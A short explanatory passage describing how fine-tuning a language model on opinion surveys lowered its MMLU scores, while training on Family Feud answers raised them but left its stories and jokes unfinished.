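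Fine-tuning on responses can also change how well a model does unrelated tasks. After training on opinion surveys, Jo's model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in almost all the subjects shown. Lower confidence alone can't explain this, so the training must also have changed which answers the model ranked first. When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books, its MMLU results improved. But the model stopped partway through about one story in three and told jokes without the punchline.
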